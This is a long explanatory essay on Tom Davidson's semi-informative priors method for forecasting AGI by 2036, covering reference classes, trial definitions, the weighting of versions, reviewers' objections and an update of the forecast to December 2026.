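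The curve that fits these data has a constant hazard, so a conjecture that has stood for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. But in Davidson's formula with one virtual success, the hazard falls with every failure. Starting from 1/170, the formula gives a 6.4% probability of AGI by 2036, while a constant hazard gives 9.0%. The data for older conjectures are too sparse to be strong evidence, but they weakly support a larger v than Davidson's.

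### Settling on 1/300

Davidson's preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". Davidson did not use a formula to combine the classes, calls all the arguments fairly weak, and says others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

Reviewers of the report suggested other reference classes, such as hard business problems, the long interval between the first idea of flight and the Wright brothers, and ancient ambitions like immortality and turning lead into gold. Davidson did not work out what these would imply, but a list of ambitions like immortality would surely give a lower figure than a list of achievements like the standard model. His estimate only partly meets Norton's demand for facts about the case at hand, because getting from the facts to 1/300 takes a good deal of judgement.

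The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made the forecast about 15%.

### How much each input matters

The table shows the probability of AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived by 2020, with each calendar year counted as a trial. The second column assumes one virtual success and trials starting in 1956, and each later column changes one of these two assumptions.

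| First-trial probability | Central settings | Half a virtual success | Start in 2000 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The forecast changes sixfold from the top of the second column to the bottom. Outside Davidson's range, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 12% and one of 1/3,000 gives 0.5%. With the central settings, no first-trial probability gives more than 20%, because the 64 failures lower the forecast even under the most optimistic prior.

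The other inputs matter less because they only affect how much the failures lower the forecast, and when the first-trial probability is low, the failures lower it only slightly. Someone who started in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given AGI a 5.1% chance of arriving in the first 16 years. After 64 years of failure, they would give it a 4.2% chance of arriving in the next 16. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not a good reason for a very low forecast. To put the chance for those next 16 years at 1%, a person would need a starting view, as of 1956, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

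This also limits the error that hindsight could introduce. Davidson chose the first-trial probability in 2021, knowing that AGI had not arrived, and may have set it lower for that reason. The 64 failures would then count twice. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, ignoring them would raise the forecast by less than one percentage point.

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by considering how much a run of failures should reasonably lower the probability of success on the next trial. If that probability starts at 1/100, a prior with 0.1 virtual successes lowers it to 1/600 after 50 failures. This seems far too much, since 50 failures in a row are not surprising at those odds. A prior with ten virtual successes lowers it only to 1/110 after 100 failures, which seems too little. Davidson prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

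That preference suits a problem about which little is known, but it is not a general rule. For the new contrast agent, using one virtual success instead of 0.042, with the same starting risk, would have raised the final estimate from 0.022% to 0.12%. The number of virtual successes also matters more over longer periods. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

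Choosing the start-time is a separate difficulty. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. One could also argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failure lowers the forecast to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability.

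Davidson objects that a year in the Bronze Age was not an attempt at AGI in the way that 1990 was. Weighting the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress reduces the 7,000 years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is then about 3%. Counting these trials as failures gives the same result as building them into the prior, because starting in 5000 BC at 1/100 and adding 139 failures is equivalent to starting in 1956 at 1/239.

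If ancient years count for less because less research was done in them, it is hard to justify counting 1960 the same as 2020, when the field was far larger. Davidson therefore also defines trials in terms of researchers and computing power, and these versions help raise his overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 to about 8%.

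## Counting trials by researchers and by computing power

AI research has grown too fast for calendar years to count as equal trials. According to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2019, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers published each year rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in two decades.

Davidson considered but rejected the obvious alternative of counting each researcher-year (one researcher's work for one year) as a trial. If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, each new year adds 11% to the trials already made. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next year would settle at 0.11/1.11, or about 10%, and would still be about 10% after a thousand years of failure. Much of the probability would also fall within a period of about 20 years, which Davidson considers too precise for someone who has little idea how hard AGI is.

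### A 1% increase in all the work so far

Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years to date as one trial. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000.

The argument for this starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers, then

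dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, new ideas become harder to find.

Davidson also assumes that φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, technology's percentage growth rate would be proportional to the number of researchers, so it would rise as their number grew. But in the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. He further assumes that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

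Let R be the total number of researcher-years so far. Dividing the equation by A^φ and integrating over time gives

A^(1−φ) / (1−φ) = δR,

so A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). If φ is 1/2, for example, A is proportional to R², and 1% more research always raises A by 2.01%, however much research came before. By the second assumption, each such increase has the same chance of producing AGI.

Decades of economic data support the first assumption, but the second is a judgement. One could instead suppose that equal absolute increases in A are equally likely to bring AGI. Davidson objects that each further 1% increase would then be more likely to bring AGI than the one before, although impressive breakthroughs do not seem to become more common in that way.

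### From 4% to 8%

If researcher-years grow by 11% a year, each year contains about 10.5 trials (ln(1.11)/ln(1.01)). The calculation also needs a first-trial probability for these new trials, which Davidson gets by converting the 1/300 already chosen for calendar years.

The conversion assumes that 1/300 a year was right for a field growing at a typical rate. Davidson takes that rate to be 4.3%, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. At 4.3%, a year contains about 4.2 trials, and the three periods in the calculation become:

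- 299 virtual years of failure at the typical rate, or about 1,265 trials;
- 64 real years of failure at 11%, or about 671 trials;
- 16 years still to come at 11%, or about 168 trials.

The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore

168 / (1,265 + 671 + 168) = 168/2,104,

or 8%, compared with 4.2% for calendar years.

In effect, each year of AI research counts as two and a half typical years. The forecast rises by a smaller factor because the years of failure also count for more, so no growth rate could raise it above 16/80, or 20%.

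Neither growth rate is certain. Davidson found no source that tracked the number of AI researchers directly over the whole period. He took the 11% rate from the growth in papers over 20 years and applied it to all 80 years from 1956 to 2036. Other sources suggest rates from 3%, the growth in AI publications over a recent decade, to 21%, the growth in attendance at the largest conferences from 2011 to 2018. The forecast is 3.2% if researchers grow at the 3% rate and 11% if they grow at the 21% rate.

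The forecast also depends on the typical growth rate. The 4.3% figure is for American research as a whole, so large, slow-growing fields influence it most. Small fields may usually grow faster. If the typical rate is 8.6%, about the highest for any individual field in Davidson's data, AI's growth looks much less unusual and the forecast falls to 5.1%.

### The largest computation so far

Many AI researchers attribute much of the field's progress to computing power. Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. A tenfold increase contains 231 such trials, so counting in tenfold increases is easier.

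Davidson starts from the amount of computation that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, that amount had increased tenfold about 11 times. The largest known system, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had used about 3 × 10²³ operations at a cost of around $4.6 million. Spending that much instead of one dollar adds nearly seven more tenfold increases, for a total of about 17.7 without AGI.

Davidson assumes that the price of computing power will fall another hundredfold by 2036 and considers two levels of spending. In the conservative scenario, the most expensive system costs $100 million, which gives 3.3 further tenfold increases in computing power. In the aggressive scenario, it costs $100 billion, which gives 6.3. Davidson notes that anyone willing to spend that much would probably have seen very promising results first.

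One way to set the first-trial probability is to convert the researcher estimate again, using an exchange rate between research and computation. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. At 11% growth, total researcher-years roughly doubled in the same period. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

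The 1,265 virtual researcher trials then become about 6,300 virtual compute trials, or 27.3 tenfold increases. In the conservative scenario, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 7%.

The forecast is sensitive to the exchange rate, which comes from a single benchmark. The conservative forecast is 13% if one doubling of researcher-years is worth only one doubling of computation, and 4.4% if it is worth ten.

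### Brains, evolution and a late start

The other way to set the first-trial probability uses biological comparisons. Davidson uses an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, that matching the brain's performance takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. On that estimate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a person's first 30 years. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, estimated that the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors performed about 10⁴¹ operations during evolution.

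The "lifetime" version counts trials from 1956 and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a system uses 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3 used about a third of that, so this version gave AGI nearly a 50% chance of arriving by 2020.

The "evolution" version gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 10⁴¹ operations, but it starts counting only at 10²¹. That is roughly what a brain performs in two weeks, and Davidson supposes that developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to find its faults. On that assumption, systems that used less than 10²¹ operations had no chance of being AGI, so their failures are not evidence. This leaves only about 2.5 tenfold increases without AGI to count as failed trials.

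A fourth version, which does not use a beta prior, gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, spread evenly over the 20 factors of ten. It suits someone who is fairly confident of an upper limit. As systems use more computation without success, the chance of AGI arriving in the next tenfold increase rises, because smaller amounts have been ruled out.

The table gives Davidson's results, which differ slightly from those the rounded counts would give.

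| Version | Virtual tenfold increases | Real ones by 2020 | AGI by 2036, spending $100 million | AGI by 2036, spending $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the researcher estimate | 27 | 18 | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 18 | 18 | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 20 | 2.5 | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread | – | 2.5 | 15% | 29% |

The average is about 15% when the four versions and the two scenarios get equal weight. The two versions that start in 1956 average 11%, and the two that start late average 20%. The evolution version treats AGI as harder than the lifetime version does, but its forecast is higher because it leaves out most of the record of failure.

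These comparisons use estimates of how much computation AGI needs, which Davidson's imaginary isolated person was not supposed to know. Davidson acknowledges this and does not literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, but included them because their results seemed broadly similar to the others. The lifetime version's result is similar, but the late-starting versions give results nearly twice as high, which is why the estimate for compute trials is 15% rather than about 10%.

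Counting trials separately by research and by computation is also artificial, since progress depends on both. Davidson suggested defining a trial by a combination of the two but did not work this out. Later forecasting models combine them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes several that use a growth model to estimate software efficiency from research inputs, then multiply that efficiency by the computation used in training.

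### Combining the versions

The three definitions of a trial give central estimates of 4%, 8% and 15%. The second and third use more information about the field but involve more speculation. They could also count the same growth twice, if whoever chose 1/300 was already expecting AI research to grow unusually fast. Davidson tried to avoid this and gave the three definitions equal initial weight.

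The weights should then change with the evidence. Davidson explains why with the example of a button that may not work. Suppose Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, and that otherwise each press has a 50% chance of making one. The first press then has a 25% chance of making a sound. If Alex keeps the weights fixed after silent presses, the second and third presses also have a 25% chance, so the probability of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But this probability must be at least 50%, because Alex gave a 50% probability to the button never making a sound. To be consistent, Alex must become more confident with each silent press that the button does not work.

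Similarly, a version that gave a high probability to AGI by 2020 should get less weight because AGI did not arrive. Davidson also assigns some probability to AGI being impossible, much as Haldane's rule does for an event that may never happen. In both cases, failures raise this probability more when the alternative made early success likely. Starting from 20%, it reaches 23% by 2020 if the alternative is a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, but 67% if the alternative is 1/10. Davidson finds such a large shift implausible and takes it as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities.

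The next table works through Davidson's central case, which assumes spending of $1 billion on the largest system in 2036.

| Version | Initial weight | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32.6% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 25.9% | 8.0% |
| Compute, from the researcher estimate | 5% | 61% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
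| Compute, lifetime | 10% | 51% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolution | 15% | 89% | 17.6% | 16% |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 100% | 13.2% | 0 |

Bayes' theorem gives the new weights from the two columns before them. Multiplying each forecast by its new weight and adding the results gives 7.4%, close to the 7.5% that Davidson reports and rounds to 8%.

With the initial weights, the answer would have been 7.6%, so updating makes little difference here. It matters more when some versions are very optimistic. For someone who gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 a year, updating lowers the forecast from 9.5% to 5.4%.

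### The results and what drives them

Davidson also calculated a low and a high estimate.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start | 0 | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight: calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight: researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight: compute | 0 | 30% | 40% |
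| Initial weight: AGI impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Annual growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest spending on one system by 2036 | – | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson got the ends of the range, 1% and 18%, by choosing several pessimistic or several optimistic inputs at once, so the range is not a statistical confidence interval. Davidson considers both ends quite extreme.

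The central forecast adds 8 percentage points in the 16 years to 2036 but only 12 more in the following 64. Epoch AI puts the forecast at about 11% by 2050. The rise slows partly because failures keep lowering the hazard, and partly because Davidson assumes slower growth after 2036, with researcher-years growing at 4.3% a year, spending on the largest system staying constant and the price of computation halving every two and a half years. Some slowdown in hiring seems unavoidable, because at 12.9% annual growth the roughly 22,000 AI researchers of 2020 would become 360 million by 2100.

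The data are the number of years since 1956, the growth in papers and conference attendance, the price of computation and the size of GPT-3. The first-trial probability, the typical growth rate, the exchange rate between research and computation and all the weights are judgements, though some are informed by data. The spending scenarios are forecasts.

Changing one input at a time in the central case shows roughly how much each contributes. Varying the growth rate across the full range in Davidson's sources, from 3% to 21%, changes the forecast for 2036 only from about 6% to 8%. Varying the first-trial probability across Davidson's preferred range changes it from about 5% to 10%. Moving the evolution version's initial 15% weight to the calendar-year version lowers the forecast to about 5%. The evolution version, which relies on guesses about animal brains and two weeks of testing, supplies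 nearly two-fifths of the central forecast.

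## Objections to the AGI prior and its record up to December 2026

Davidson's central prior makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, with a probability of 1 in 300, although nobody could have built it in the first year of research. This happens because the prior assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Each failure then lowers the probability for the next trial, so the first year always has the highest probability.

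Davidson calls the assumption unrealistic and offers two defences. One is that nobody has to believe it. The calculation amounts to a probability distribution over how many years the work will take. With one virtual success and 299 virtual failures, the probability that AGI arrives in year n is

299 / ((298 + n)(299 + n)).

One defence of this curve is that a person can adopt it directly if its shape seems reasonable, without thinking of years as draws from an urn. The other is that models with a more realistic shape in the early years give similar forecasts for 2036.

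### Several parts, or several steps

AGI needs ability in many areas, such as vision, planning and social skills, and researchers might develop these abilities separately. In one of Davidson's models, AGI arrives when researchers have finished several independent parts, each with its own beta prior. Davidson sets these priors so that the chance of AGI within a century of 1956 is about 25%, as in the central case.

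With two parts, each needs an even chance of completion within 100 years, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That takes one virtual success and 100 virtual failures per part. The probability that researchers have finished both after n years is

(n / (100 + n))².

The probability of AGI is about 1 in 10,000 after one year, instead of 1 in 300. It reaches 15.2% by the end of 2020 and 19.8% by the end of 2036. Given no AGI by 2020, the probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore a little over 5%. Davidson's results for other cases are similar.

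| First-trial probability in the one-part model | One part | Two parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The forecasts rise with the number of parts because each row keeps the probability for the first century fixed, so taking probability away from the early years leaves more for the later ones.

If the chance of completing all 100 parts within a century is held at 25%, each part must have about a 42% chance of completion in its first year. That is hard to believe of anything worth calling a part of AGI. Someone who thinks the parts are hard should lower the 25%, and Davidson leaves that adjustment to the reader. He also shows that a very low forecast results from starting at 1/1,000, assuming 100 parts and matching the models over 500 years instead of 100. He thinks it reasonable to give this view some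 weight, but not to be confident in it.

Davidson simulated a second model in which researchers must complete ten steps in order and can finish at most one a year. The annual chance of AGI starts even lower and takes about 50 years to overtake the simple model's. After that, the two stay within a factor of about two of each other.

This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. In the two-part model, someone who knew only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020 should have been 56% sure that researchers had finished one part and 44% sure that they had finished neither. If one part remained, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 16/180, or 8.9%. If both remained, it was the square of that, or 0.8%. Weighting these two probabilities by 56% and 44% gives the forecast of just over 5%. Davidson's imaginary isolated person is not allowed to study AI systems, but anyone who had studied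 those of 2020 and was sure that both parts remained should have given a forecast almost seven times lower.

The models also assume that the parts are independent. Davidson acknowledges that this is fairly unrealistic, since solving two parts quickly would suggest that a third is easy too.

### What counts as the first trial

Readers of Epoch AI's 2022 explainer disagreed about whether a "first trial" means anything. One commenter argued that for any particular invention, the earliest attempts have practically no chance of success, but success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries without success. On this view, no attempt stands out as the first, and an early attempt's chance of success has no bearing on the chances of later ones.

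Another reader answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as filaments. Carbonised cotton would have worked if Edison had tried it earlier, so each test had roughly the same chance of success. The critic replied that Edison's search came at the very end of the development of electric light, decades after Humphry Davy's first electric lights. A constant chance might describe that short search, but not the whole history.

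The critic seems right about the history. Davidson can still use "first-trial probability" as a label, because with one virtual success, 1/300 just means an even chance of AGI within 299 years. If the prerequisites for AGI fell into place only recently, a forecaster can also start counting later. Starting at the end of 2020 with the same 1/300, and counting six years without AGI by the end of 2026, gives a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 2.6% when starting in 1956.

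That small difference is misleading, though. Davidson got 1/300 from the whole histories of research fields, including the long periods before success was possible. A field that has just acquired the last prerequisite should have a much higher chance of success each year, and we can't tell from a list of past failures whether a field has reached that point.

### The academic reviews

Davidson published three academic reviews with the report, all of a draft with a central estimate of about 7%. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that a single figure of 7.3% was too precise, given how vague the question was and how many of the inputs were judgement calls. They suggested either a wider range or an imprecise probability. A range can mean that one reasonable person may believe 3% and another 12%, while an imprecise probability means that the evidence doesn't justify any single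 number. Davidson agrees that only the first significant figure is meaningful, but still gives a single number.

The economist Robin Hanson begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers with those that scatter their key assumptions through the text. He also worries about which part of the distribution Davidson uses. If the true distribution is concentrated in the middle, a simple falling curve may get the median date roughly right but be badly wrong about the earliest dates, and the 2036 forecast is about early dates.

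Davidson's own models illustrate the problem. They all give AGI about a 25% chance within the first century, but the probability reaches 3% after about nine years with one part, 21 years with two and 39 years with 100. The forecasts for 2036 agree because those early years were over by 2020. That would not help if the true lump started in, say, 2025.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt of its kind he had seen, but would not bet money on its conclusions. The chance of success could change for reasons the model leaves out, such as a breakthrough, a government hostile to AI, or a military attack on a country that seemed close to AGI. He also objected to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 1/2 probability of heads, although much more is known about the first. A beta prior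 keeps some of this information in its virtual counts, but a forecaster who reports only "8%" leaves it out.

Halpern would keep a set of weighted priors and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Davidson replied with an example of how this could change a decision. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing has a payoff of 1 in either case. Of five equally weighted priors, one treats AGI as near and four treat it as far off. The expected payoff from investing is 3/5, so someone who maximises expected payoff does not invest. The worst-case regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so someone who follows Halpern's rule invests.

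Under that rule, the decision depends heavily on which priors are in the set, because a single alarming one with enough weight can determine it. Ordinary expected value can also favour acting on a small probability. If investing paid 13 when AGI is near, an 8% chance would be enough to justify it. A related argument, in a comment on the essay *Broad Timelines*, is that most people should focus on early dates because work aimed at them has more leverage.

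### The forecast at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026 there had been 70 years without AGI, and ten remained until the end of 2036. Davidson's calendar-year version then gives

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379,

or 2.6%. Laplace's rule gives 10/81, or 12%.

| Version | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 | AGI by 2036, given none by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, calendar years | 20% | 12% |
| Calendar years, 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
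| Calendar years, 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Calendar years, 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Researcher-years, from 1/300 | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Nearly all of the fall comes from having fewer years left. In the central calendar version, the chance of AGI in the coming year fell only from 1/364 to 1/370.

Davidson calculated in advance that the combined forecast would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Those figures imply a chance of about 3.6% that AGI would arrive between 2021 and 2025.

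Counting by computing power can use up trials much faster. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations adds 2.5 tenfold increases, or about 580 trials if each trial is a 1% increase in computing power. Davidson's conservative spending scenario allowed for 3.3 tenfold increases by 2036, to about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Once a developer exceeds that amount without producing AGI, the scenario has no trials left, and the forecaster needs a new guess about spending.

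The aggressive scenario reaches about 6 × 10²⁹ operations. If the largest run by the end of 2026 used 10²⁶, the version based on the researcher estimate gives a probability of 3.8/51.3, or 7.4%, for AGI by 2036. If the largest run used 10²⁷, the probability is 5.4%. With the end point fixed, faster growth in computing power lowers the forecast, because the model counts every larger system as another failure, however capable it is.

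### Experts who can see the systems

Two founders of the AI company DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 ("It's Soon") that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Both have spent their careers trying to build AGI, which may make them optimistic, but they also know far more about AI systems than Davidson's isolated person does.

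AI experts' earlier forecasts were more cautious. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reproduces Karnofsky's summary of them, which put the probability of transformative AI at about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. The 2036 figure is still two and a half times Davidson's 8%.

"Minimal AGI" sounds like an easier target than AGI as Davidson defines it, and his method is poorly suited to such distinctions. He concedes that the judgements behind the first-trial probability might not change if the goal became slightly easier or harder.

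Even so, the gap looks too wide for definitions to explain. The central calendar version gives AGI a 1/370 chance of arriving in 2027. Raising that to 65% would require the evidence Davidson excludes to be nearly 700 times as probable if AGI arrives that year as if it does not. Direct evidence can be that strong. Davidson's example is the next iPhone, for which nobody needs a prior once the release date is public. He also thinks the method is less useful when people can measure how much of a project is complete, or when clear warning signs would come first. Counting years does not help to determine whether the AI systems of 2026 are such signs.

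In 2021 Davidson thought the excluded evidence was a reason to lower the forecast. He listed as a weakness of the method that its near-term forecasts were too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. He suggested ruling out the next few years, which can only lower the forecast for 2036. Anyone who trusts Hassabis or Legg would now need to raise that forecast by a large factor.

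### Mathematical conjectures in 2026

One of Davidson's reference classes has since had a severe test. He took each notable mathematical conjecture to have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a year. For 100 open problems, that predicts

100 × 0.5 / 170 = 0.3

solutions in six months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That is about a hundred times as many.

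Davidson's figure comes from conjectures collected from Wikipedia, while djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. This difference cannot explain much of the jump, because djbinder found fewer than 32 resolutions on the second list from 1992 to 2025. That is less than one a year, and 1/170 predicts about 0.6. The old rate therefore seems to have been roughly right for the new list before the jump.

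Counts of this kind need care. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier and someone had only just noticed. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, judges in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated, but calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude measure. These are good reasons to distrust a difference of 50%, but give little reason to doubt a hundredfold difference.

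Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the change in how people look for proofs to the summer of 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and sceptical mathematicians began to try them out. A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the computation for all ten solutions cost about $2,000 at its usual prices. Years in which mathematicians can run such searches are very different trials from the years before.

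A rule that treats all years alike adapts far too slowly to such a change. From 1992 to 2025, the 100 problems provided about 3,400 problem-years with at most 31 solutions. Adding the six months with 32 solutions gives at most 63 solutions in 3,450 problem-years, or 1.8% a year. At that rate, we would expect 0.6 solutions among the 68 open problems in the next six months, compared with 32 in the previous six.

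A base rate therefore depends on the method of search as well as the difficulty of the problems. Thirty-four years of data were a fair guide while the method stayed roughly the same, but nothing in them indicated that it was about to change. This undermines any argument that AGI must be improbable in the next decade because the rate of success was low in the past. It doesn't show that the chance of AGI has also risen a hundredfold. Mathematicians can state a conjecture exactly and check a proof, and building AGI may be harder to break into tasks of that kind.

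Davidson's researcher-year version could partly account for a new method if AI systems that do research count as researchers. It gives a 5.0% chance of AGI by 2036 if total research effort keeps growing by 11% a year. If AI systems instead raised that total a thousandfold by 2036, the number of additional trials would be about 694 instead of 105, and the forecast would be 26%.

### Testing a forecast of 8%

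The absence of AGI up to December 2026 is very weak evidence about whether Davidson's 8% was a good forecast. The central calendar version gave six more years without AGI a probability of 98.4%, and even Laplace's rule gave them 91.5%, so those years favour Davidson's version over Laplace's by a factor of only 1.07. They favour it by a factor of only about two over a forecast that gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

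The arrival of AGI by 2036 would be stronger evidence. It would favour a forecast of 50% over one of 8% by about six to one, and a forecast of 8% over one of 1% by eight to one. It would not prove the 8% wrong, since events with that probability happen about one time in twelve. It also would not show that the isolated person had reasoned badly, since a sensible starting point can be far from the best forecast for someone who has looked at the state of AI.

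A better test would apply the method to many technologies. Davidson suggests listing what people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century and checking how the method's forecasts would have turned out. The list would have to be long, because with 25 independent forecasts of 8%, there is a 12% chance that none comes true even if every forecast is sound. With 100, the expected number that come true is 8, and anything from 3 to 13 would be unremarkable.

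The forecasts would also have to be reasonably independent, which is difficult if one invention can lead to many others. The 32 mathematical problems were solved within six months largely because of one change in method, so their solutions are much closer to one surprise than to 32.
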